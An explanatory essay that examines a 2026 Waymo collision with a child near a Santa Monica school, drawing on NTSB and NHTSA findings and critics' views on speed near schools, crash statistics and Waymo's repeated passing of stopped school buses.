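At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned onto a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and quickly crossed between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

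Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if both figures are right, the car handled the emergency well.

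But the model starts when the girl becomes visible. Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that it leaves out how carefully the car should have been driving before that. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has taken up the same question. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The car could have estimated from these that a child might run out, even before this girl was visible.

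If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped before reaching her, because braking from 17 mph to 6 mph removes as much energy as braking from about 16 mph to a stop. The limit where she crossed was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, which is 1.6 seconds of travel at 17 mph. NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's cars keep to the posted limits around schools.

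This calculation is open to hindsight bias, because almost any collision would have been avoidable at some lower speed. A fair judge has to ask whether a policy of driving at 15 mph past a busy school was worth the delay, given what was known beforehand. Over 200 metres, it would add about 3.5 seconds to the journey. If children run out there even rarely, the case for the slower policy looks strong even without knowing about this crash. Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, called on Waymo to release its video.

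In its account dated 3 March 2026, the NTSB says investigators have not yet determined the probable cause of the crash. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reported a conclusion that the car "did not behave recklessly", but that conclusion does not appear in the NTSB's account. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution, and its opening notice does not answer that question.

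### One crash and many trips

A single crash can prove that a policy has a serious flaw. The Cruise crash was enough, without statistics, to show that the software could move a car with a person underneath. More data would be needed to determine how often this would happen, or whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall.

Judging estimates and rates takes many cases. In the braking example, 100 similar episodes would lead to one motorist's death on average if the risk were 1%, and four if it were 4%. Chance could easily hide that difference. Over 1,000 episodes, the averages would be 10 and 40, which are easy to tell apart. But a manufacturer should not wait for so many deaths. It can instead measure following distances in ordinary traffic and simulate what would happen if the car braked.

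Waymo has by far the largest public record. Quartz (2026) reports that, over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Such percentages are based on few crashes. Waymo earlier reported a 92% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, or 48 fewer, which implies about four crashes where human drivers would have had 52. Because so small a count varies by chance, it is compatible with any reduction from roughly 80% to 98%, though even 80% would be a great improvement.

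That average can't show whether the cars drive carefully enough outside schools, because a policy can be excellent on most streets and poor on a few. Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. In the first incident NHTSA investigated, a car stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions. Someone who judged only by outcomes would have found nothing wrong, although the cars were breaking a rule that protects children.

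According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency began a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it, since the period after the fix was almost a year long and a growing fleet may have met many more buses. To find out, investigators need to know how many times the cars met a stopped bus, and how many violations they committed, before and after the fix.

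Outsiders cannot calculate even a basic crash rate for most other companies because, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, these companies publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to. The Institute also notes that two notorious crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco, were enough to shut down the Uber and Cruise programmes.
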